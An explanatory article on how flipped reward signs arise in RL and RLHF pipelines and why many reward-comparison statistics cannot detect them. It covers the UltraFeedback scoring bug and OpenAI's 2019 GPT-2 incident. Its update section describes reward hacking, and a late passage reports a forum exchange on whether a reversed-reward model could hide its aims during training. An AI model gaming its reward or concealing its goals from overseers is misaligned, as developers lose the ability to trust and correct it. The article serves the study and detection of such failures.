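# Reward comparison measures that cannot detect a flipped reward sign

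## Rewards, policies and what reversing a reward does

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each outcome or to each step towards it, and designers use this function to express which outcomes they want. A stray minus sign in the code, or a column of ratings read the wrong way round, can multiply every reward by minus one. Training then works as well as before, but the system learns to seek the outcomes the designers wanted least.

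Such an error is often not obvious in the numbers that researchers compute about rewards. Several common statistics for comparing rewards, summarising regret (the return that a policy loses against the best one) or describing behaviour are sign-blind, meaning that they have the same value before and after the reversal.

### Reward, policy and expected return

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat starts by switching the heater roughly at random, and over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because that earns more reward. If the reward were reversed, the learning process would appear to work normally, but the thermostat would learn to heat the room when it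 is warm and not when it is cold.

The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. $J$ puts all policies in an order, and training looks for the one at the top. Language models are a simpler case: the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the episode ends there. For a single prompt, $J$ is then just the mean reward of the responses that the model gives,

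$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward.

### Training from human preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn a reward from data. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, then learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual method, as Lambert sets it out, assumes that

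$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" columns of the dataset makes training produce the negative of the reward it would otherwise have learned. The fit is equally good, so it does not reveal the swap. This happens because the probability that a reward $r$ gives to the swapped choices equals the probability that $-r$ gives to the real ones.

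The comparisons determine the reward's sign. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain indistinguishable after infinitely many noisy comparisons of this kind. Comparisons between complete courses of action leave open a constant offset in the return and the reward of situations that can never arise, but not a reversal. So if a learned reward is reversed, the cause is probably in how people understood the question, recorded the answers or used them in code.

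Developers next train the language model itself to score well. They start from a model $\pi_0$ that already writes decent text, and they charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one would rarely give. The objective is mean reward minus $b$ times this divergence,

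$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the positive number $b$ (most papers write $\beta$) sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/b\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/b)$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Lambert gives the same derivation line by line. The formula is older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control-theory results from 2005 and 2007.

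Reversing the reward turns $\exp(r/b)$ into its reciprocal. If training would have multiplied a response's probability by 20 before rescaling, it now divides it by 20. The factor still multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a policy close to this optimum produces fluent text with the wrong content. OpenAI saw a similar result in 2019, when a sign error steered a GPT-2 model toward text that raters had marked lowest.

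The effect of a minus sign depends on which terms it negates. If it negates the whole objective, including the KL term, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from the starting policy. The optimal policy then always gives a single response that combines a low reward with a low starting probability. For a language model, that response is most likely gibberish, which somebody would notice.

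The same objective covers training with a verifier, a program or model that marks answers right or wrong. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of $r$ differs. However, developers now often omit the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the models trained without one. As $b$ shrinks toward zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the highest-scoring response, which is the worst one when the reward is reversed. Real runs stop short of that limit, and Lambert notes that training on a model's own samples tends to keep it near its starting point even without a penalty.

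### Changes that preserve the ranking, and the one that inverts it

Two rewards can look quite different and still rank every policy the same way. Adding a constant to the reward of every response raises every $J$ by that constant, so the order of policies by $J$ stays the same. This can fail in tasks with many steps if episodes vary in length, because a positive constant added to each step rewards the agent for making episodes longer. Multiplying the reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies every $J$ by $k$, which also preserves the order. However, it changes the policy that KL-penalised training produces, since scaling the reward by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $b$ by $k$.

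Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode nearly all of this cancels. Each state's potential enters once on arrival and leaves again on departure, and only the first state's potential remains:

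$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that the policy has no influence on the initial state, so every policy loses the same amount of return. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

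The cancellation requires that both policies start from the same distribution of states, a condition that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) includes in its version of the result. Suppose one policy earns 5 starting from a state with potential 4, and another earns 3 starting from a state with potential 0. After shaping, they earn 1 and 3, so their ranking reverses even though there is no sign error.

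*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on distances between reward functions, cites a theorem of Skalse and Abate on when two rewards give the same ordering of policies. In a fixed environment, this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, a positive multiplier, and a reshuffling of reward among an action's possible next states that leaves the average unchanged.

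Multiplying a reward by a negative number reverses every strict comparison between policies. The return of any policy under $-r$ is minus its return under $r$, so $J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$ becomes $-J(\pi_1) < -J(\pi_2)$, and the best policy becomes the worst. The ordering stays the same only if all policies tie. A lemma in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that multiplying a reward by a non-negative number multiplies the best achievable return by that number. This rule fails for $-1$, because the best achievable return is then minus the lowest return under the original reward.

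Reading a rating scale backwards also reverses the reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, it turns a rating $r$ into $11 - r$, so 9 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 9. Since $11 - r = (-1)\cdot r + 11$, this is negation plus a harmless constant. Ratings near the middle barely change (5 becomes 6), so examples with middling ratings reveal little about whether the scale was reversed.

The same mistake can happen with comparison scales. Lambert shows a common five-point scale on which 1 means that response A is much better and 5 means that response B is much better, and an eight-point scale that runs in the same direction. Anyone who reads a high number as favoring A has replaced the rating $r$ with $6 - r$ on the first scale or $9 - r$ on the second, though a tie on the five-point scale stays a tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training, and the resulting file no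 longer shows which way the scale ran.

### Four responses

As an example, suppose one prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. Their true rewards are $T = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, and a learned reward model gives them $L = (3, -1, 1, -3)$. The model scores the best and worst responses correctly but swaps the rewards of the middle two.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Correlation with T | Pairs in the right order |
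|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (true) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| L (learned) | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 |
| −L (learned, reversed) | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −0.8 | 1 of 6 |
| −T (true, reversed) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 of 6 |

All four rewards average zero, so the correlation of $T$ and $L$ is the sum of products, $9 - 1 - 1 + 9 = 16$, divided by the sum of squares, 20. The reversed model $-L$ orders only B and C correctly, the one pair that $L$ orders incorrectly. Its highest-scoring response is D, the worst of the four.

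If the starting model gives each response with probability one quarter and training uses $b = 2$, the solution under $L$ gives A 64% of the time, C 24%, B 9% and D 3%, for a mean true reward of about 1.7. Under $-L$ it gives D 64% of the time and A 3%, for a mean true reward of about $-1.7$. The starting model's mean true reward is zero, so training on the reversed reward is worse than not training.

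A reward can order every response correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Policies can mix responses, so their ranking depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which counting pairs does not measure. If D's true reward were $-30$, the order of the four responses would be the same as before, but a policy that gives A half the time and D half the time would drop from 0 to $-13.5$. It would then rank far below "always C" (at $-1$) instead of above it.

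### Single, joint and partial flips

A single flip reverses only one of the two rewards being compared. This happens, for example, when a training loop negates $L$ but the evaluation still uses $T$. The correlation changes from 0.8 to $-0.8$ and the pair count falls from five to one, but the squared correlation is 0.64 both before and after the flip.

A joint flip reverses both rewards, as when one script reads the rating scale backwards while preparing both the training set and the test set. The comparison is then between $-L$ and $-T$. The correlation is still 0.8 and the two still agree on five of six pairs, even though both now rank D highest. Correlation and pair agreement depend only on how the two rewards relate to each other, which a joint flip doesn't change. Detecting the flip requires information beyond the two rewards, such as the fact that A is better than D.

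A partial flip reverses the reward on only some inputs or labels, for example when one of two annotation vendors uses 1 for the best rating and the other uses 10. Its effect on an average depends on how many items it reverses and which ones. Swapping a random tenth of the evaluation labels would lower an accuracy of 83% to about 77%, which looks like ordinary annotator noise. Which items are reversed can matter even more than how many. $L$ is a partial flip of $T$, with the signs of B and C reversed, and its correlation of 0.8 would look like that of a decent but imperfect reward model. Reversing A and D instead also changes two of the four responses, but it produces $-L$, which has a correlation of $-0.8$ and ranks the worst response highest.

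## Reported sign errors in training code and preference data

A human preference passes through several pieces of code before it changes a language model, and any of them can reverse it. A script stores the annotator's choice as a label. Training then fits a reward model to the labels by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model's scores match them. The language model's training loop takes a score from the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, and passes the result to an update step, which makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

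Let each step have a sign $s$, equal to $+1$ if the code is right and $-1$ if it is reversed. The policy then maximises

$$s_{\text{update}}\Big(s_{\text{label}}\,s_{\text{loss}}\,s_{\text{score}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;-\;s_{\text{KL}}\;b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big).$$

A sign error in the labels, the loss or the score reverses only the reward, one in the penalty reverses only the penalty, and one in the update reverses both. Because the signs multiply, two errors can cancel. If one script swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns and the training loop also negates the score, the policy still learns what the designers wanted. Fixing only one of these errors then reverses the reward, even though a reviewer who checks the changed line will find it correct.

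Public reports of confirmed sign errors are rare. The two best-documented cases date from 2019 and 2023. Most of the relevant material from 2025 and 2026 concerns noisy labels, or conventions that make a sign error easy, without proof that anyone made one. This may partly reflect what people choose to publish. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed reinforcement learning runs on language models, Verma (2026) writes that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

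### Labels: the UltraFeedback error

UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 critiques several responses to each prompt and gives each response an overall score. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the official grading prompt, which defines 1 as the worst score and 10 as the best. Developers turn these scores into preference pairs by taking the top-scoring response as the chosen one.

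In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback dataset by score, highest first, and read through them. Many were bad and had highly negative critiques, yet their score was 10. According to the bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), responses that the judge had scored 1 or less appeared in the dataset with high scores, such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5.

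Those values could come from code that multiplies any score of 1 or less by ten, which a programmer might add in case the judge sometimes answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The code would then turn a score of 1 out of 10 into a 10. This explanation is a guess, but one of the repairs dvsrepo suggests, dividing the affected scores by ten, would undo that multiplication.

Argilla reported the problem to the dataset's maintainers and to the H4 team at Hugging Face, which had trained its Zephyr model on these scores. In *Update README.md*, an edit to the description of Argilla's own model, dvilasuero added that the H4 team ran an extra experiment to validate Argilla's replacement scoring.

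To count the bad records, a colleague of dvsrepo's ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 but a clearly negative critique, and Argilla's announcement puts the number at roughly 2,000. The classifier gave a 99% positive rating to one critique stating that the response had provided no output.

The error was a partial flip, since it moved the lowest scores to the top and left the rest alone. The colleague also computed the correlation between a response's score and the sentiment of its critique, taking the top-scoring response for each prompt and looking at progressively higher-scoring subsets (the thresholds are inferred from the shrinking counts):

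| Lowest score included | Records | Correlation of score with critique sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,670 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 61,895 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 58,044 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 42,703 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 9,964 | −0.60 |

The correlation is an unremarkable 0.35 over nearly all the data but −0.60 among the highest scores. Narrowing the range of scores would normally weaken a correlation, but it would not cause a reversal this large. The roughly 2,000 bad records are only about 3% of the total, so an average over the whole dataset hides them. They still do harm, because a response whose score jumps to the top of the scale becomes the chosen response for its prompt.

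Testing on held-out data wouldn't necessarily help. If developers build the test set from the same scores, about 3% of its pairs contain the same mistake. The error is a joint flip for those pairs, so a reward model that has learned to score empty answers highly is marked correct on them.

While the dataset awaited repair, Argilla built new pairs from the average of four ratings (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness) instead of the overall score. According to its announcement, this changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. That figure measures how often the two scoring methods produce different winners, not the error rate. The misrecorded scores can explain only about three percentage points of it.

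Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs and described the preference data as the only difference from Zephyr. Notus scored 91.42 on AlpacaEval against Zephyr's 90.60, and 7.30 on MT-Bench against 7.34. So neither benchmark would have revealed the bad records in Zephyr's data. The comparison can't show how much damage those records did, though, because the new method changed far more pairs than those with errors.

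### Reversed labels without a bug

Some preference pairs are reversed even though all the code is correct. Argilla's data-cleaning tutorial describes a dataset in which the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always assumed to be the better of the two, so the pair was reversed whenever the other model's answer was better.

Human choices are also noisy. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to flag doubtful labels in two public datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF (dialogue) and TL;DR (summaries). The researchers flipped every flagged label, which was 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second. They then trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. On both datasets, the model trained on the flipped labels improved more over the starting model than the one trained on the original labels. This suggests that flipping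 corrected more labels than it spoiled, though many of the flips may have been wrong.

Similar disagreement appears in AI-graded data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public datasets with an independent reward model and found that the GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback often conflicted with that model's scores. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from data based on UltraFeedback, in which the prompt asked for only a single integer from 1 to 14. The rejected response gave the right number and a short explanation, while the chosen one gave the right number and then answered a long series of unrequested problems. The method estimated a probability of about 0.037 that this label was correct.

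None of these papers reports a sign error in the code that produced the labels, so it is weak evidence of a bug when a model's predictions disagree with a fifth of a dataset's labels. A bug that flipped a random 3% of labels would also be hard to notice amid so much disagreement. Argilla could find the UltraFeedback error because the bad records all had scores at the top of the scale and each came with a written critique that contradicted its score.

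### The reward model's loss

The usual loss for a preference pair is $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. Lambert gives an equivalent form that also appears in the literature, $\log(1 + e^{\,r_r - r_c})$, with the scores in the opposite order. A programmer who switches forms without swapping the scores trains a reversed reward model.

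Readers on a course forum reported that an early version of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) printed this loss without its minus sign. The current version has the minus sign. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reproduces the formula without it, which supports the forum's report, although the omission could have originated in the survey. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), has the same problem. It defines its "loss" as the average log probability of the option that people chose, which training should increase rather than decrease.

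These were almost certainly misprints and not errors in the code. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. A reversed reward is very unlikely to have produced that result. The risk is that someone will implement the printed formula literally.

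If someone implements the loss as printed, a chosen response that scores 2 points higher than the rejected one gives a loss of $\log\sigma(2) \approx -0.13$, and one that scores 2 points lower gives $\log\sigma(-2) \approx -2.13$. Minimising the loss therefore favours the wrong order, and it keeps widening the gap because $\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling as $z$ falls. This mistake is easy to spot in the logged loss, which is always negative, whereas the correct loss is always positive. Swapping the two columns of the data is harder to spot because the loss stays positive.

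### Reading the score

Even a correct model can give a reversed reward if the code that reads its output assumes the wrong convention. For example, the original paper on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and a widely used library define the same quantity in opposite ways.

In GAIL, a policy learns to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, looks at behaviour and outputs a probability $D$ that says where it came from, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's. In the original paper, $D = 1$ means that the behaviour came from the policy. The policy should then make $D$ small, and the paper gives it a cost of $\log D$ to minimise. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library, explains that its developers chose the opposite convention, in which $D = 1$ means the expert. Under that convention $1 - D$ plays the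 part that $D$ plays in the paper, so the cost becomes $\log(1 - D)$. The library trains on rewards instead of costs, which adds a minus sign:

$$R = -\log(1 - D).$$

The network actually outputs a number $L$, the log odds of "expert", with $D = \sigma(L)$. Since $1 - \sigma(L) = \sigma(-L)$, the reward is

$$R = -\log\sigma(-L) = \log(1 + e^{L}),$$

which rises with $L$, as it should. Behaviour with $L = 2$, which the discriminator considers 88% likely to be the expert's, earns about 2.13. Behaviour with $L = -2$ earns about 0.13.

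If a programmer negates the paper's cost $\log D$ to get a reward and uses it with the library's labels, the reward becomes $-\log\sigma(L)$. This swaps the two values, so expert-like behaviour receives 0.13 and unconvincing behaviour receives 2.13. All rewards are still positive and in the same range, so the numbers don't look wrong. The library reduces the risk of this error by stating the convention in the name of the function that computes $L$, `logits_expert_is_high`.

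Reward models for text present a different hazard, because many of them output more than one number. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects newsletter post about a tool for testing reward models, explains that developers usually build these models with a standard Hugging Face text classification class, which outputs one score per category. A reward model should have a single output, but the post found that many published ones have more. Some of the extra outputs are intentional, since certain models score several qualities separately.

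Anyone using such a model has to choose which output to treat as the reward. The forum post *PPO using TRL*, by someone training language models with a popular library, found some published code that takes the first output and some that takes the last. According to the post, when a two-output model is trained on preference pairs, the library averages the loss over both outputs, $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(c_1 - r_1) + \log\sigma(c_2 - r_2)]$, where $c_1, c_2$ are the outputs for the chosen response and $r_1, r_2$ are those for the rejected one. Training raises both outputs for chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so either output gives a reward with the right sign.

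For a test with simulated labels, Ziegler and colleagues used a two-category classifier of Amazon reviews and took its log odds that a review is positive as the reward. The log odds that the same review is negative are exactly minus that number, so with a classifier that reports the two separately, reading the wrong one would reverse the reward. Whether it is safe to take a model's first output therefore depends on how the model was trained.

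Interconnects also gives results for a published cost model, whose higher outputs mean worse responses. Someone had run it through the testing tool as though it were a reward model. On 985 prompts from a version of UltraFeedback, it scored the chosen response higher only 45.2% of the time, with an average score of 3.61 for chosen responses and 3.77 for rejected ones. Random guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 45.2% is about three standard errors too low, which is a real but weak sign of reversal. A strong reward model reached 76 to 78% in the same test. The user who reported the problem was worried because the result changed with the batch size (the number of prompts processed at once), and the investigation focused on that. The agreement rate below 50% apparently caused less concern.

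Some apparent sign errors are false alarms. In *Why the chosen rewards are negative?*, GeneZC asked about a model whose chosen responses had negative rewards. Methods such as DPO define a response's reward as $b\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, so it is negative whenever training has made the response less likely than it was initially. This can happen to both chosen and rejected responses. GeneZC noted that the chosen responses still had higher rewards than the rejected ones. The direction of the preference was therefore correct, because preferences depend only on differences between rewards.

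### The update

Standard software for training neural networks minimises a loss, while reinforcement learning maximises return. Programmers therefore have to insert a minus sign at the update, and they can forget to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "wrong sign of loss" in a table of common bugs and gives the symptom as a policy that gets worse while the loss decreases.

A similar symptom can occur even when every sign is correct. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the components of the reward first when that happens. The cause usually suspected is reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good.

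*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a kind of sign error. Many training methods compute an advantage for each response, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An inaccurate reward model can get that sign wrong for some responses, which is in effect a partial flip that nobody programmed. The paper demonstrates this with eight possible actions, each described by six features. Both the true and the learned reward give three features a weight of 1.0, but the learned reward gives the other three 0.4 while the true reward gives them −0.1. Two of the actions have only features on which the two rewards disagree. The learned reward gives these actions the highest advantages in the group, although their true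 advantages are negative, so training promotes actions it should suppress.

### The GPT-2 incident

The best-known sign error in language model training happened at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Paid labellers read four continuations of a passage and picked the best, with instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

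According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a refactor (a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged) introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the opening passage was. The authors described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

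The model produced explicit text, rather than just sad text, because the labellers had taught the reward model to rank explicit text lowest, below anything gloomy. When the sign changed, explicit text ranked highest. The output was worse because the reward model had learned the labelling instructions well.

OpenAI suggested a safeguard like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller halt the training. The suggestion implies that labellers were seeing the model's output while the researchers slept. They could mark each continuation as bad, but they couldn't see from the system that their marks were having the opposite of the intended effect.

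OpenAI's description of the bug is confusing at first, because reversing both the reward and the KL penalty should produce gibberish. We can compare the four combinations of signs by adding a fifth response, G, to the earlier example with $L = (3, -1, 1, -3)$ and $b = 2$. G is a string of gibberish with a reward of 0 and a starting probability of one in a billion.

| Reward | KL term | Optimal policy | Resulting text |
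|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Penalty | A 64%, C 24%, B 9%, D 3% | Fluent, good |
| Reversed | Penalty | A 3%, C 9%, B 24%, D 64% | Fluent, bad |
| Correct | Bonus | Always G | Gibberish |
| Reversed | Bonus | Always G | Gibberish |

With a penalty, G's probability stays below one in a billion whichever sign the reward has. With a bonus, the best policy always gives the single response with the highest value of reward minus $b\log\pi_0(y)$. This value is $3 + 2\log 4 \approx 5.8$ for A under the correct reward and for D under the reversed reward. For G it is $2\log(10^9) \approx 41.4$ under both, so the best policy gives this improbable response whichever sign the reward has.

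A missing KL term would not explain the incident either. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without one, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The reward model had been trained on ordinary text, and its scores were unreliable on anything else. Only a reversed reward with a KL term that still worked as a penalty fits the fluent, explicit output that OpenAI saw.

The likely explanation lies in what OpenAI meant by "the reward". In the paper, the quantity that training maximises is a combined reward,

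$$R = r - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which already includes the KL term. Flipping the sign of $R$ gives $-r + b\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and this rewards gibberish. That matches OpenAI's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If the bug also flipped the KL term inside $R$, that term changed sign twice and came out as a penalty again:

$$-\Big(r + b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big) = -r - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

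In the pipeline notation, $s_{\text{update}}$ and $s_{\text{KL}}$ were both $-1$. The two errors cancelled for the KL penalty, but only one applied to the reward. *the true story of how gpt 2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video posted on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the incident the same way and suggests that somebody may have deleted a minus sign from a variable that the code used in both places. According to the script, OpenAI has never revealed the exact details, so the reconstruction is a plausible guess.

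### Whether a sign error could be worse than an ordinary failure

OpenAI's account started an argument on forums about AI risk. People who worry about very capable AI usually imagine a system that is indifferent to human welfare and harms people because they are in its way. One reader of the GPT-2 post pointed out that a reversed reward could lead to something worse. A system that accurately learned what people value and then pursued the opposite would seek the outcomes people most want to avoid, some of which might be worse than extinction. The reader had thought such outcomes would require a near-miracle, and asked whether that was still reasonable now that a leading laboratory had already reversed a reward by mistake.

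Some replies argued that a sign error could produce the worst possible world only if almost everything else went right, including the system's account of human values and its optimisation. With a poor account of human values, a reversed sign would produce something strange, but probably not the worst possible world. When the reader answered that GPT-2 had met these conditions, a commenter replied that its output was nowhere near maximally bad. The objection is fair, since the model only wrote short continuations of book passages, and the reward captured little more than their tone. The commenter also predicted that reversing the reward of a future system that writes programs would make it write mostly harmless garbage.

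The prediction about garbage is less convincing, because GPT-2 didn't write garbage. In work published in 2022, a company that makes machine-learning software for drug discovery deliberately reversed the toxicity term in its objective and left the biological activity term alone. Within six hours the software had generated one of the most potent known chemical warfare agents, along with many molecules that it predicted to be deadlier. As with GPT-2, one term of the objective changed sign while another kept the output realistic.

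Another objection was that developers would notice the error in time. A commenter who had often made sign errors in training runs said that the system usually just failed to learn. The commenter expected developers to switch off a system trained from scratch on a negated objective, as OpenAI had done, and saw less than a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The commenter took the danger more seriously if somebody inserted a goal into an already very capable system, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

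Current practice lies between those two cases. Developers apply the reward to a model that has already learned a lot from text, so they cannot count on a reversed reward to make learning fail. However, the reward changes the model's behaviour over many updates, and anyone who reads samples during training can see the change. OpenAI's researchers didn't read any until training was over, so the incident supports the claim that people will catch such errors only if somebody is looking. One participant asked whether a reversed system could hide its aims until after training, and was told that it would need time to learn how to deceive and would reveal its aims before then. That answer is weaker for a model that has learned some of the skills needed for deception before developers apply the reward.

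The participants also disagreed about how much attention the problem deserves. One first put the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it about tenfold after reading the replies. Another thought that even one in a million was too high for an outcome this bad, especially when the remedy could be as simple as an extra hour spent checking the code. The commenter who had given the one-in-a-million figure objected that it mostly reflected discomfort with naming smaller numbers and was no basis for action. This commenter expected sign errors to happen again, but without much effect on the world, and thought that warning AI researchers about them might lead the researchers to dismiss more plausible concerns about AI.

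## Testing whether a measure responds to the sign

Negating the reward and recomputing a reported number shows whether a sign error would have changed it. This test works for any measure and doesn't require the training run. It can often be done by hand, by substituting $-R$ for $R$ in the formula and checking whether the result changes.

### The substitution test

Comparing $s(R)$ with $s(-R)$ shows whether a statistic $s$ that describes a single reward responds to the sign. In the four-response example, the true reward $T = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ and its negation $-T$ both have a variance of 5 and a range (highest score minus lowest) of 6, so neither statistic can detect a flipped sign.

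But one match like this is weak evidence that a measure ignores the sign. The scores in $T$ are symmetric around zero, so $T$ and $-T$ contain the same four numbers and even have the same maximum, 3. With asymmetric scores such as $(5, 1, -1, -3)$, reversing the sign lowers the maximum from 5 to 3. One example in which the value changes is enough to prove that a measure responds to the sign, but proving that it never responds takes algebra.

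A measure that responds to the sign is useful only if you know what value to expect. Skewness, for example, is positive when a distribution's long tail is on the high side, and flipping the sign of the reward flips the sign of the skewness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score very short answers and found positive skew in every model. If a new model had strongly negative skew on the same test, it would be worth checking for a flipped sign. This would only be a hint, because a correct reward can also have negative skew.

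A comparison $d$ of two rewards needs three substitutions:

1. Compute $d(R, -R)$. If it equals $d(R, R)$, the measure treats a reward and its reversal as identical.
2. Compare $d(R_1, R_2)$ with $d(R_1, -R_2)$. If they are always equal, the measure is sign-blind under a single flip.
3. Compare $d(R_1, R_2)$ with $d(-R_1, -R_2)$. If they are always equal, the measure is sign-blind under a joint flip.

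If a distance obeys the triangle inequality and the first step gives zero, the second step is unnecessary. The inequality gives $d(R_1, -R_2) \le d(R_1, R_2) + d(R_2, -R_2)$, and if the last term is zero, reversing the sign of $R_2$ cannot increase its distance from $R_1$. Reversing it back cannot increase the distance either, so the two distances are equal. Similarity scores need not obey this inequality, so the second step remains a separate check for them.

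The size of $d(R, -R)$ is hard to interpret without knowing the measure's scale. The ordinary Euclidean distance between $T$ and $-T$ is about 8.9. Between $0.01\,T$ and $-0.01\,T$ it is only 0.09, even though those two rewards still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to normalise rewards before comparing them. On a simulated robot arm, they estimated the distance from the original reward to be 1.71 for its negation and 1.38 for a random reward.

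The second substitution shows how easy a reversal would be to detect in a particular case. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, reversing one changes the correlation to -0.8, a difference of 1.6. If the correlation is 0.05, the difference is only 0.1, which sampling error could hide in a small test set.

Negating only some of the scores tests partial flips in the same way. If the scores average zero and a random fraction $p$ of them are negated, the correlation with the original reward is about $1 - 2p$ in a large sample. It is 0.8 when 10% are negated and $-0.8$ when 90% are. The squared correlation is 0.64 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a small labelling problem from an almost complete reversal.

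### Why a joint flip cancels out

Many distances between rewards apply a linear transformation $c$ to each reward, divide the result by its norm $n$ (a measure of its size), and take a norm of the difference. They include EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and the STARC distances whose last step is a norm. Write $u(R) = c(R)/n(c(R))$ for the transformed and normalised reward. Then

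$$u(-R) = \frac{-c(R)}{n(-c(R))} = \frac{-c(R)}{n(c(R))} = -u(R),$$

$$d(-R_1, -R_2) = \|{-u(R_1)} + u(R_2)\| = \|u(R_1) - u(R_2)\| = d(R_1, R_2).$$

The first line holds because $c$ is linear and a vector has the same norm as its negative. The second line uses the same fact about norms.

If the same faulty code flips the sign of both a reward and the reference it is compared with, the distance between them is exactly what correct code would have given. Collecting more data or using a different linear transformation or norm won't expose the fault.

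*WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, correlates the success rates obtained under different learned reward designs. Many of the correlations exceed 0.9, but the paper cautions that this does not rule out a bias that the rewards share. A sign error in shared code would be an extreme case of such a bias.

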